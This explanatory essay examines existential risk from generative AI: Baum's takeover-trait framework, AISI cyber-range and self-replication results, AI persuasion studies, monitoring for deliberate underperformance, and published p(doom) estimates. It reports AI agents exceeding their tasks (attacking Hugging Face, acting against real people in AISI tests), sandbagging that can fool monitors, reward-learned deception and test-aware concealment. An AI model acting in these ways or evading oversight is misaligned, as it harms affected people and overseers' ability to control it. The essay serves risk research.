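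Reading about extinction raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. It did not lower their rating of AI's capability to cause immediate harm, which rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment. In every group of the third experiment, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

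The one sign of distraction came in the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This drop narrowly missed the usual standard of significance after correction for the number of hypotheses tested, and it disappeared in the larger third experiment, where the rating rose slightly. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, and with that many tests a few results will look significant by luck. Chance is therefore the most likely explanation, though the findings are a little more mixed than the paper's title suggests.

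*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, overstates the study's findings when it takes them to show that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". The experiments measured opinions straight after people had read five short items, not after years of coverage. People can also rate two dangers as serious without choosing between them, but a government that hires ten experts on loss of control has less money for experts on discrimination. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the study does not establish what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

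The evidence on money and policy is thinner and mixed. DAIR itself received $1 million over three years from the Ford Foundation in 2021, and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023, a few months after that spring's surge of public alarm about extinction. President Biden's executive order that October covered fraud, discrimination, privacy and jobs as well as dangerous capabilities. But only one of the four round tables on risk at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November dealt with AI's effects on society. The others dealt with misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control.

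Later events also fit poorly with the charge that existential risks were taking attention from discrimination. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) notes that policymakers had moved away from existential risks by the Paris summit of February 2025. If the charge were right, discrimination should then have received more attention. But that same month the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias, while adding a team on criminal misuse. President Trump had already revoked Biden's order. Competition and a wish for economic growth seem to have displaced both concerns.

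Some critics argue that warnings about extinction work as advertising for AI companies. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines whether each supposed effect exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it distracts from present harm. It finds a simpler explanation for the investment, which is that ChatGPT attracted the money and the rapid development that followed made people worry. The critics have a stronger case when executives warn about distant dangers while resisting regulation of their current products, because this could well delay action on present harm.

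Brookings made a better argument for putting present harms first, which was that time and money were limited and AGI was far off. But part of that argument is now weaker. In July 2025, Brookings said there was "not a shred of evidence" that agents were close to doing AI research even at the level of an ordinary technician. A year later, agents did nearly all the engineering for two AI research projects, though the research was poor.

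Campaigners against existential risk now have their own reason to talk about present harms. Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for advocacy groups, found that warnings of extinction had not produced a lasting public movement. In their tests, messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raised more concern. If they are right, talking about present harms could draw attention to AGI rather than away from it.

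### Remedies that serve both

The UK government argued that work on today's risks helps prepare for some future ones because it shows which safeguards work. This argument is most convincing for agents, since limiting the tools and networks they can use would reduce accidental break-ins now and make it harder for a more capable system to escape control. Janjeva and colleagues recommended in 2023 that developers record every action an agent takes, keep a person involved in its decisions and write down the worst it could do. Good records might have let OpenAI identify its agents before Hugging Face announced the attack.

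Several other measures help in the same way. Better security protects hospitals and power grids from criminals, from AI agents acting outside their instructions, and from the kind of attack that starts Kasirzadeh's scenario. Independent tests before release can check for both discrimination and dangerous abilities, and companies can learn from each other's failures if they are all required to report incidents. DAIR demands that companies disclose their training data and answer for what their models produce, which would also make a future system easier to investigate.

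Some remedies address only today's harms or only the risks from a later general system. Labeling synthetic images would not stop a rogue agent, and paying artists for their work would not make AGI safer. International inspection of the largest training runs, which Kasirzadeh compares to controls on nuclear weapons, would not help someone whose voice a fraudster has cloned. She proposes central controls of this kind for decisive risks. For accumulating risks, she proposes a network of specialist regulators that each monitor one sector and share their findings.

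Publishing a model in full lets outsiders look for bias and faults, but it also lets criminals remove the safeguards. Once the model is published, the developer can't take it back.

A safeguard that works today may also fail against a more capable system. In another of the British scenarios for 2030, a company releases a system it calls AGI, and evaluators cannot tell whether it is safe or has recognized that it is being tested and is hiding how it would otherwise behave. Experience with today's agents would help those evaluators only if the later system failed in ways they had learned to detect.

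## Whether a general system built from generative models would be destructive

An AGI that fooled its evaluators would still need the means to cause a global disaster and a reason to do so. Baum built his 2024 risk analysis on this distinction. He listed the traits that an AI system might need to take over the world and assessed how far the LLMs of the time fell short of them.

### Seven traits and an equation

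Baum took six abilities from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and added a seventh trait, dangerous goals.

| Trait | Meaning | What Baum found in the LLMs of the time |
|---|---|---|
| C1. Intelligence amplification | Raising its own abilities, for example by getting more computing power, copying itself or rewriting its code | Modest gains in single subjects, such as coding, from training on problems that LLMs had made up |
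| C2. Strategizing | Planning for distant goals despite intelligent opponents | Poor results even on simple planning tasks |
| C3. Social manipulation | Getting people to help it, knowingly or not | Real promise, with many false or irrelevant statements |
| C4. Hacking | Exploiting security flaws for its own purposes | Useful to human hackers, but unable to run an attack alone |
| C5. Technology research | Leading the development of new technology, such as weapons | A tool for human scientists |
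| C6. Economic productivity | Earning money, or doing so much of the economy's work that people become unnecessary | Real promise, but loss-making companies and unreliable output |
| C7. Dangerous goals | Pursuing goals that would lead it to take over and cause a catastrophe | Unresolved |

He combined them in a simple equation:

$$R = P_T(C_1, \dots, C_6) \times P_K(C_7)$$

R is the risk of a takeover catastrophe from a particular system. P_T is the probability that the system can take over, which depends on the six abilities. P_K is the probability that a catastrophe follows if it can.

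Baum did not say how to calculate P_T from the six abilities, because they strengthen one another. A system that talks an employee into revealing a password uses manipulation to hack, and one that earns money can spend it on computing power. He warned that the six might be neither necessary nor sufficient for a takeover. He kept his descriptions short because a detailed list could help somebody build a dangerous system.

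In his summary of the paper, Baum wrote that LLMs fell particularly short on amplification, strategizing, hacking and research, and had significant limits on the other two. He thought strategizing was probably the most important of the six. He concluded that P_T was low, perhaps very low, for the models of the time.

He would not turn "low" into a number because nobody has observed an AI takeover, companies keep important facts about their models secret, and even the developers don't understand how LLMs work inside. He also didn't expect much from surveys, because there may be no real experts on the question. But he refused to call the probability zero, since models might have undiscovered abilities, the list might be wrong, or a model might be hiding what it can do.

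Baum had two kinds of takeover in mind. In one, a single system rapidly becomes far more capable and seizes control. In the other, people gradually hand the economy over to many AI systems, until switching the systems off would cause a breakdown. Amplification matters most for the rapid kind. The gradual kind requires no secret plot and depends more on planning, persuasion and economic productivity.

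Baum recommended that governments watch these traits for warning signs. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 on the traits he listed is much less reassuring than his assessment. The judgements below follow his method but are not his conclusions.

### Hacking

The biggest change is in hacking. Baum saw a gap between LLMs that help a human hacker and LLMs that carry out an attack by themselves, and in tests that gap has mostly closed. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) builds cyber ranges, simulated company networks for models to attack. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a 32-step range called The Last Ones. Claude Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three. Mythos Preview also completed a second range, which no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts.

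AISI also measures how long the individual hacking tasks that models can complete would take an expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had lowered its estimate to 4.7 months. Those rates amount to nearly threefold and nearly sixfold growth in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. It is unclear how much better, because Mythos Preview succeeded every time on all six of the tasks that take an expert eight hours or more.

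AISI's cyber range The Last Ones had weak defences and a way in that its designers had planted. AISI's next range, Zero Energy, had stronger security and no planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both Astra models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The models received a goal but no advice on how to reach it. They formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments and built their own tools. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

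The perfect score came under conditions that favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards. A mistake in the network's setup let the models reach internal services that they should have had to break into, and some standard Windows protections were off because they didn't work well in the simulation. The network was also small, and no security team was watching it. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team.

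AISI nevertheless called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", as The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports. Haigh and AISI can both be right, because a bigger budget or a better harness would probably help the models, and human defenders would hinder them. The attack on Hugging Face in July showed that agents can break into a real company, but the company noticed. A takeover would require a system to hold many defended networks for a long time while people tried to remove it, and none of these ranges tests whether a system can do that.

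### Persuasion

Baum already thought LLMs showed promise at manipulating people, though his evidence was thin. GPT-4 had reportedly claimed to have a vision impairment to get a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep robots out. LLMs had also done well at a text game in which one player secretly kills the others.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) now provides much better evidence. It reports four experiments in which 6,923 people chatted by text with a person or an AI, without knowing which. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. The strongest human persuaders were 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, had paid time to prepare and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They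 moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something neutral, and the AI models moved it 4.6 points further. Forty-three of the debaters returned after eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have said in their place. The AI still moved opinion 4.1 points further than they did.

The AI won mainly by writing more. Its average reply was 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it only tied the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect very well, better than the number of accurate claims did.

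In the fourth experiment, participants could give away some or all of a £1 bonus. Talking to the AI raised the average donation to Save the Children by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for professional canvassers who had raised money for that charity.

These effects mostly faded. Among the people whom Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on donations had disappeared within five months. This seriously limits gradual influence over politics unless people talk to the AI often. It matters less for a system that needs one engineer to approve one request, since the persuasion only has to last until the engineer approves it. But the participants were strangers paid to chat, and nobody asked them to do anything against their training or their employer's rules. The experiments show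 that the gap in persuasion has narrowed considerably, but not that an AI could talk its way past the people who guard it.

### Planning and self-improvement

Baum defines strategizing to include both pursuing distant goals and coping with intelligent opposition. Models have become much better at pursuing distant goals. Baum's example in 2024 was a model's failure to write a reversible sentence. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy lasted 42.6 hours. The time horizons that METR measures also rose over this period.

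There is much less evidence about intelligent opposition. The guards in ARC-AGI-3's maze game follow fixed rules, and AISI's ranges have no human defenders. Cicero did outwit people at Diplomacy in 2022, but a separate planning program chose its moves. So the gap that Baum considered most important has narrowed a lot on tasks without intelligent opponents, but few tests have included one.

On amplification, Baum wrote that he would be much more concerned if existing LLMs were doing most of the leading research on new ones. Anthropic reported that Claude led about a quarter of its AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision. That does not meet Baum's condition, but it is much closer than anything he could observe in 2024.

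A system could also amplify itself by spreading copies. AISI runs simplified tests of the skills this would take, such as passing a bank's identity checks or buying computing power. On 11 of these tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. These two were better at getting money and computing power than at installing themselves on new machines and staying there. AISI thought they would probably fail in real conditions. That assessment is more than a year old, and installing copies and keeping them running depends partly on the computer skills that have improved most since then.

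### Research and economic power

AISI's results on laboratory science also stop in 2025. By then, models scored almost 90% higher than human experts on questions about fixing failed experiments. People without scientific training had 4.7 times the odds of writing workable instructions for recovering a virus if they used a leading model instead of the internet alone. But models still struggled to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, from start to finish. The trial in which novices with LLMs did no better at laboratory tasks than those without also suggests that laboratory work requires more than good written advice.

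Baum's standard for this trait is high, because the AI would have to lead the development of new technology by itself. The Astra models did something like this on a small scale when they carried out original security research to get through Zero Energy. Such work is easiest in software, where a failed experiment takes seconds and costs a few cents. Outside software, a system needs laboratories and people, and even in AI research, models still show poor judgement. Models have moved closer to Baum's standard in computer attacks, but much less so in physical technology.

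As for economic productivity, Baum's doubts about whether LLMs could cover their costs look out of date for Anthropic. But Anthropic decides how to spend its revenue, so the money doesn't give Claude any power of its own. The gradual kind of takeover depends more on how much work people hand over. AISI found that people were increasingly trusting agents with high-stakes activities such as transferring assets. However, none of the models that Hong tested on real office work met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, so an economy that runs without people is still a long way off.

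### Dangerous goals

Baum gave token prediction as an example of a dangerous goal. An advanced LLM whose only goal was to predict tokens might turn the whole world into a factory for doing so, killing everyone as a side effect. He also considered the possibility that LLMs only recognise patterns in text and don't understand the world, in which case they might never come up with the idea of escaping and gathering resources. But he noted that a system with no awareness of the world probably couldn't take it over anyway. Models can now work out the structure of an unfamiliar network and break into it, so we can no longer rely much on their ignorance to keep us safe.

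The token factory is not very convincing either. Aaronson asked what ChatGPT's goal was. One could say it was to be friendly and helpful, to predict the next token, both, or neither. He thought powerful AI systems might likewise have partial or changeable goals, instead of pursuing a single one at any cost. Reinforcement learning has made his question harder to answer, because models now also learn from rewards for thousands of different tasks.

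The observed behaviour is worrying in a more ordinary way. Besides the break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) mentions an incident in its own tests in which agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. These agents ignored limits while trying to do what people had asked. In its report on models up to October 2025, AISI found no evidence of models trying to copy themselves or deliberately doing badly on a test without being told to.

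The evidence on abilities has changed a lot since 2024, while the evidence on goals is still poor. In Baum's equation, if P_T is 1%, R can't exceed 1%, however bad the system's goals are, but if P_T rises to 90%, R is nearly the same as P_K. The closer AI systems come to being able to take over, the more the risk depends on what they would do with that ability. Whether an AGI descends from language models could matter here, because it could affect the system's goals.

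### Reasons to expect a safer system

Researchers used to worry that an AI would follow its instructions too literally. For example, an AI told to cure cancer might experiment on people against their will because its programmers had forgotten to forbid it. An AGI built from LLMs would start with a great advantage here, because human writing contains a vast amount about what people want and consider wrong. A model trained on that writing has already learned most of the exceptions that people don't think to include in their instructions.

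In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023), the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini discussed agents that store their goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary text and call on an LLM to act on them. They argued that this design makes AI systems much easier to align, and therefore makes a loss of control less likely, because it eases three familiar problems. Developers can state a goal in words instead of using a reward formula that the system might satisfy in some unintended way. The system is less likely to learn a different goal that happens to fit its training examples. And people can find out what it plans to do by reading its stored text.

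The argument assumes that the text determines what the agent does. That was reasonable in 2023, when an agent was mostly a harness around a model trained to predict text. Developers now train the model itself to succeed at long tasks, so it can acquire habits that appear nowhere in its written goals. For example, nobody at OpenAI had written an instruction to attack Hugging Face.

Aaronson gave a broader reason for optimism, which is that he rejects the orthogonality thesis in practice. That thesis, which many people who fear AI accept, holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, so a machine far cleverer than Einstein could devote itself to making paperclips. Aaronson believes at most in what he calls the "Pretty Large Angle Thesis". He accepts that some brilliant people have worthless or terrible aims, but thinks it usually takes some effort to separate intelligence from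 good goals. He credits education with improving what people want as well as their ability to get it, and with helping to end slavery and emancipate women. He also points to the Second World War, in which the more moral side attracted many of the best scientists, partly because it was more moral.

The usual reply is that understanding values is different from holding them. A successful fraudster, for example, understands a victim's hopes and fears well. Aaronson grants that an AI could master moral philosophy to deceive people better and never apply it to its own goal, but he denies that this would happen easily.

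His historical examples are all about people, who share instincts such as sympathy and shame that education can build on. A reader of his blog made the related point that evolution gave people their drives, while engineers will choose those of an AI. This weakens the argument as applied to AI in general, but less so for LLMs, since they learn from the writing of people who have those instincts. The main question is whether LLMs acquire anything like the instincts or only an excellent description of them. Good behaviour in conversation can't settle this, because either would produce it.

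In another, more practical comment on Aaronson's post, the computer scientist Boaz Barak doubted that an AI could pretend flawlessly to be obedient until the moment it took over, because AI systems never do anything flawlessly. Image classifiers still made embarrassing mistakes after more than a decade of progress. If he is right, a system with bad intentions would probably give itself away before it took over. The incidents of 2026 give this some support, since people did find out about them. But a deceptive system would only have to be good enough to pass the tests its developers happened to run.

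### Reasons to expect a more dangerous one

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to deceive people as well as to take shortcuts. If a model earns a reward by misleading its grader without the grader noticing, it becomes more likely to do so again. Pre-training on human text does little to prevent this and may encourage it, since human writing also describes many kinds of lying and cheating. Baum noted that when LLMs wrote about avoiding being switched off, they might have been repeating patterns from human writing. Repeating those patterns could still cause harm if a model can act on what it writes.

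Language training also gives a model the ability to manipulate people. An AGI built from LLMs would start with the skills that beat champion debaters, while one trained mainly on video and robot movements might understand physics better but would have to learn how to persuade people.

Developers can partly check on today's models by reading the reasoning they write out before acting. AISI has studied whether this would reveal a model that was underperforming on purpose, for example to hide a dangerous ability. Models can underperform when told to, sometimes subtly enough to fool an automated monitor. AISI compared monitors, which read a model's output and reasoning, with probes, which look for signs of deception in its internal activity. In small models, the probes worked well on both easy and hard tasks, while the monitors got worse as the tasks got harder. On a larger model doing a complex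 job with tools, both became less accurate. Detection is difficult partly because deliberate failures look much like genuine mistakes, which models make more often on hard tasks.

AISI expects that more capable models may be able to do complicated work while writing down fewer steps, which would leave the monitors less to read. Later models might therefore lose the readable reasoning that is an advantage of today's LLMs. Developers could choose to preserve it, but a company whose model works faster without writing everything out would have a commercial reason not to.

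Building an AGI from LLMs probably reduces the danger that it will misunderstand what people want, but does much less to reduce the danger that it will understand and do something else. The benefit also depends on how much of the final system's behaviour still comes from human text. That share may shrink as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, and Baum warned that models trained on synthetic data might drift away from human values. An AGI developed directly from ChatGPT could therefore lack much of what made ChatGPT fairly easy to direct.

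### If the successor has another design

Generative models might also help bring about an AGI that is not built like them, if revenue from them funded its chips or they wrote its code. Most current safeguards would then do little to protect people from it. Developers train LLMs to refuse harmful requests made in words, check their written reasoning for signs of danger, and tune probes to the internals of particular networks. A system that planned its actions in the abstract summaries LeCun favours might produce no written reasoning to check.

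Such a design might have advantages. For example, its planner scores the predicted result of each action, and that step is an obvious place for developers to add prohibitions. But they would have to express those prohibitions without the help of a model that can already interpret what people mean, so they would face the old problem of machines following instructions too literally.

Some safeguards don't depend on a system's design. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the testing organisation Apollo Research, think policy can't yet be based on a system's abilities and tendencies, because researchers understand too little about which ones lead to a loss of control. They recommend concentrating instead on where people use a system, which tools it can reach and what it has permission to do. This would also help against malfunctions, which Baum's equation leaves out. Stix and colleagues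 argue that a malfunction could cause a loss of control even if the system's goals were perfectly good.

They expect companies and governments to give AI systems more access over time because doing so will bring money and strategic advantage. They think that once a system has enough access, society is highly unlikely to avoid a serious threat indefinitely, though they give no probability. Limits on access also have to hold when the system itself tries to get around them. At Zero Energy, the Astra models started with no login credentials and gained control of the research network's administrator account.

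## Estimates of the probability

Most published estimates of the danger from AI don't mention generative models. Scott Aaronson's estimate fits this question best. In March 2023, he gave a probability of about 2% to the generative AI race playing a central causal role in human extinction, and a similar or maybe higher probability to it playing such a role in saving humanity.

His question covers both links, because the race has to contribute and extinction has to follow. It is also broader than whether LLMs will become AGI, since a disaster would count even if the race contributed mainly by funding a different design or hurrying the people who built it.

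### Why he said 2%

The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz asked Aaronson why he put the risk at only 2%. Aaronson replied that the number depended crucially on the wording. Even before AI, he put the probability of some existential catastrophe in the coming century much higher than 2%, through nuclear war, climate change or the collapse of ecosystems. He also expected AI to be involved somehow in any such catastrophe, because it would be part of everything people do. But he pictured the survivors sitting round a fire and arguing about how much AI had to do with it. That scenario falls outside his 2% both because AI is not clearly central to it and because some people are still alive.

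He had several reasons for keeping the figure low. In *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, he discussed the open letter calling for a pause and wrote that he could not fill in all the gaps in the story leading from a GPT-5 training run to everyone's death. He could imagine such an ending, but he could just as easily imagine one in which GPT-5 helped save the world, and he saw no reason to think the first was a thousand times more likely. This explains why his two estimates were so close. If the race causes extinction in 2% of futures and prevents it in another 2%, humanity's chance of survival stays the same. Two stories can be equally easy to imagine without being equally likely, so this is a weak basis for either estimate.

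Aaronson also expected some warning. In an interview on Filan's AI risk podcast (Filan, 2023), he said it was more plausible that AI systems would gradually learn to deceive, and do it badly at first. Someone had asked GPT to write a sorting program that secretly treated the number five differently. GPT wrote one with a condition called "not five" that was true when the number was five. Aaronson compared this to the deceptive ability of a preschooler. He agreed that if AI went directly from harmless chatbots to systems that were secretly plotting and able to win, humanity would probably be doomed. His low estimate therefore depends a good deal on gradual progress.

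Another of his reasons, which he called an emotional answer, explains his feelings better than his estimate. Bullies had tormented him at school for being clever, and he disliked being asked to fear a machine because it was clever. He said the best he could do to justify the 2% was to base it on other subjective probabilities, which would end in "made-up numbers with no further justification".

### The other 2%

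About two weeks earlier, in *Should GPT exist?*, Aaronson had given a 2% figure with a quite different meaning. He defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept in exchange for everyone learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions, to the extent that they have answers. He confessed that his own might be as high as 0.02.

Aaronson's 2% is the highest chance of doom he would accept, though some readers took it for a forecast. An early commenter on the post who did distinguish the two thought nobody could reasonably put the chance of doom below about 30%, and said it was therefore inconsistent for Aaronson to support GPT with a limit of 2%.

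Aaronson's forecast was about the same as the limit he set in his thought experiment. The bargain in that experiment guarantees all the answers, while the real race could lead to extinction without any answers, or to a rescue that the bargain doesn't include. The matching numbers therefore don't show that he found the race just barely acceptable.

Later that month the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander began a list of estimates in Astral Codex Ten (2023) with the 2%. The list continued with the philosopher Will MacAskill at 3%, the median machine learning researcher at 5–10%, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano at 10–20%, the average person working on alignment at about 30%, the forecaster Eli Lifland at 35%, Holden Karnofsky at 50% and Eliezer Yudkowsky at over 90%. Alexander's own estimate was around 33%.

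Alexander noted that Karnofsky had answered only a "somewhat related question", but attached no such note to Aaronson's 2%. Aaronson's figure excludes disasters that humanity survives, disasters in which AI is only a secondary cause, and any caused by AI from outside the generative AI race. A reader of the list would wrongly assume that it covers disaster from AI in general. Aaronson was certainly less worried than Alexander, but the gap between his 2% and Alexander's 33% exaggerates the difference.

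Aaronson has since become more worried. In his 2025 post *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, written after he read a draft of a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, he said that he should have reached his current position earlier and that governments needed to be more cautious about AI. He still doubted that an AI could build robot factories and cover the earth in self-replicating machines within days without running into practical obstacles. He gave no new probability. When Aaronson (2026) announced that he would host Soares at the University of Texas the following February, he gave no estimate either. The 2% estimate is therefore more than three and a half years old and probably understates the probability he would give now.

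### Splitting the number into factors

A single figure like 2% doesn't show which part of the argument a person doubts. It is more informative to split it up:

$$P = P(\text{AGI by a date}) \times P(\text{generative models central} \mid \text{AGI}) \times P(\text{extinction} \mid \text{both})$$

The vertical bar means "given", so the second factor applies only to futures in which AGI arrives by the date, and the third only to those in which generative models were also central to it. The numbers below are illustrations, not forecasts.

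| AGI by the date | Generative models central, given AGI | Extinction, given both | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 2% |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.4% |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 14.4% |

All three rows use the same estimate of when AGI will arrive, yet the highest product is 36 times the lowest. The second row fits someone who thinks LLMs are close to a dead end, and the third fits someone who expects LLMs to grow into AGI and doubts that people could control it. Two people can also reach the same product for opposite reasons. Someone who gives AGI only a 20% chance, but thinks extinction would follow one time in five, gets the same 2% as the first row (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.2). New evidence that AGI is coming soon should alarm that person much more than someone with the first row's estimates, who already expects it.

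The product also differs from the total risk of extinction from AGI. In the first row, AGI has a 40% chance of arriving by the date without generative models being central. If that kind of AGI is equally dangerous, it adds another 2%, for a total of 4%. Someone with these beliefs could answer "2%" to Aaronson's question and "4%" to a question about AGI in general.

Several routes to extinction are missing from the formula:

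- AGI could arrive after the chosen date.
- Generative AI could help to cause extinction without any AGI, for example by helping someone to engineer a disease or by making a nuclear war more likely.
- Generative models might have no place in AGI's design but still hurry its developers into skipping safety work. Whether the second factor includes this depends on what "central" means, just as with "contribute".

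A missing route can matter a lot when the rest of the estimate is low. If generative AI had a 1% chance of causing extinction in some other way in the 20% of futures without AGI by the date, that would add 0.2 percentage points, which is a tenth of the first row's total but half of the second row's. When a formula like this gives a very low number, the routes it leaves out may be the bigger part of the risk.

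### More steps, different answers

*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, instead lists four ways humanity might survive. The science might turn out to be too hard. Humanity might ban the research. Powerful AI systems might have goals that keep them from destroying people. Or people might reliably detect and disable the systems whose goals would lead them to do so. Disaster requires all four of these layers of protection to fail. To estimate the total probability of disaster, the paper considers how likely each layer is to hold if the earlier ones have failed.

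If each of the four layers has a 68% chance of holding, for example, and they fail independently, the chance of disaster is 0.32⁴, or about 1%. But the layers may fail together. A race that made a ban impossible would probably also leave less time to work on AI's goals and on oversight. If the last two layers have only a 20% chance of holding once the first two have failed, the risk rises to about 6.6%. These figures are also invented.

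Cappelen and colleagues argue that an optimist would have to be unreasonably confident in these stories to rule out any significant risk. Looking ahead a few thousand years helps their case. The science could quite believably stay too hard for 20 years, but this is much less believable for 2,000. They also count near-extinction and a permanent loss of human autonomy as failures to survive, so their question is considerably broader than Aaronson's.

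An estimate built from a long chain of steps can also be far off if the forecaster is slightly too cautious or too bold at every step. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%* (2026), a forecaster worked through 11 claims that must all be true for AI to cause doom. If each claim is 90% likely given the ones before it, the probability that all 11 are true is 31%, but it falls below 9% if each is 80% likely.

The same forecaster's estimate had risen since the previous year, mostly because of a change in method rather than developments in AI. The earlier method included an adjustment that reduced the figure by more than a factor of ten, which the forecaster later decided was completely wrong. The estimate from the 11 claims alone is now 42.22%, and the final estimate, which also accounts for other considerations, is 17.42%. Reporting these figures to two decimal places is hard to justify when one choice of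 method can change the result so much.

### What surveys say about each factor

For the first factor, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 who had published in leading AI venues. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a demanding definition that Cremer also used. But when researchers were asked when machines could fully automate every occupation, the 50% date was 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close. The 69-year difference suggests that many respondents had no settled forecast and that their answers depended heavily on how the question was worded.

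These answers also predate the reasoning models and agents that have since changed many people's minds. Hassabis now expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, but he uses his own definition of AGI and has a company to promote.

Estimates of the second factor are much harder to find. AAAI's respondents judged whether scaling current approaches would produce AGI, not whether the first AGI would contain an LLM. Baum cites a 2021 study by Cremer in which experts were divided over whether deep learning could handle every type of intelligence, but that division can't be read as a probability. Patel's estimate of 70% for AGI by 2040 through scaling and better algorithms and hardware comes closer, since it is roughly the product of the first two factors, but it is one podcaster's judgement from 2023. A sound forecast would first need a test that people could apply afterwards, such as whether most of the first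 AGI's computing went into a network pre-trained on human data. Without such a test, forecasters could disagree about who had been right even after AGI arrived.

AI Impacts asked how likely it was that progress in AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that 1,321 researchers answered this version of the question. The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

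The question's wording affected the answers here too. AI Impacts asked a separate group how likely the same outcome was to result from people being unable to control advanced AI, and their median was higher, at 10%. A disaster with one particular cause can't be more likely than the same disaster with any AI-related cause. Naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

None of this gives the third factor directly, because the question mentions neither AGI nor generative models, has no deadline, and counts disempowerment as well as extinction. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that included a narrower question, whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, people with records of unusually accurate predictions. The two groups had months to exchange arguments, with prizes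 for persuasive ones, but their estimates hardly moved closer together. Superforecasters earned their records on questions about the next few months or years, and it is unclear whether their accuracy carries over to an event with no precedent. AI experts know more about the technology, but people who fear it may be more likely to study it.

### Famous people's numbers

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic in September 2026 after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a warning about AI. Millions of people discovered that AI researchers routinely discuss the probability of human extinction, which they call "p(doom)".

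A second article, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, collects several of these figures. It points out that some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of control over society. The figures therefore don't all seem to estimate the probability of the same outcome.

| Who | Figure | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Aaronson, 2023 | About 2% | The generative AI race plays a central causal role in human extinction |
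| AI researchers, 2023 | Median 5% | AI advances cause extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | "Doom", with no single definition |
| Dario Amodei | 10–25% | A catastrophic outcome |
| Elon Musk | Around 20% | "Doom", with no single definition |
| Scott Alexander, 2023 | About 33% | People die because of AI |
| Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher | 99.99% | "Doom", with no single definition |

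LeCun said only that doom was "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". He presumably meant this to reassure, but the comparison sets no upper limit on his estimate unless he also says how likely he thinks nuclear war is.

Part of the disagreement would disappear if everyone answered the same question. For example, someone might put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20%, think half of such catastrophes would kill everyone, and expect the generative AI race to be central in three quarters of those. Their answer to Aaronson's question would be 7.5%, which is nearly four times his 2% rather than ten times. Yampolskiy and Aaronson would still disagree, because no such conversion can bring Yampolskiy's figure anywhere near Aaronson's.

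### What language models answer

In November 2026 Kauk asked 241 LLMs from 33 developers AI Impacts' exact question, five times at each reasoning setting a model offered. At default settings, the models' median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of models gave answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. Their answers varied a fifth as much as the human researchers' did. When he asked them to choose among four causes, they chose loss of control over AI in 88% of answers.

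The 10% figure does not rest on 241 independent estimates, because the models learned from much of the same text, including the published surveys and well-known guesses. The models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations, and may have relied on them in others without saying so. Developers also train their models in how to discuss sensitive subjects, which may make the answers more alike. Kauk himself thinks the answers are unlikely to reflect independent judgement, and warns that they could suggest a consensus that doesn't exist among people.

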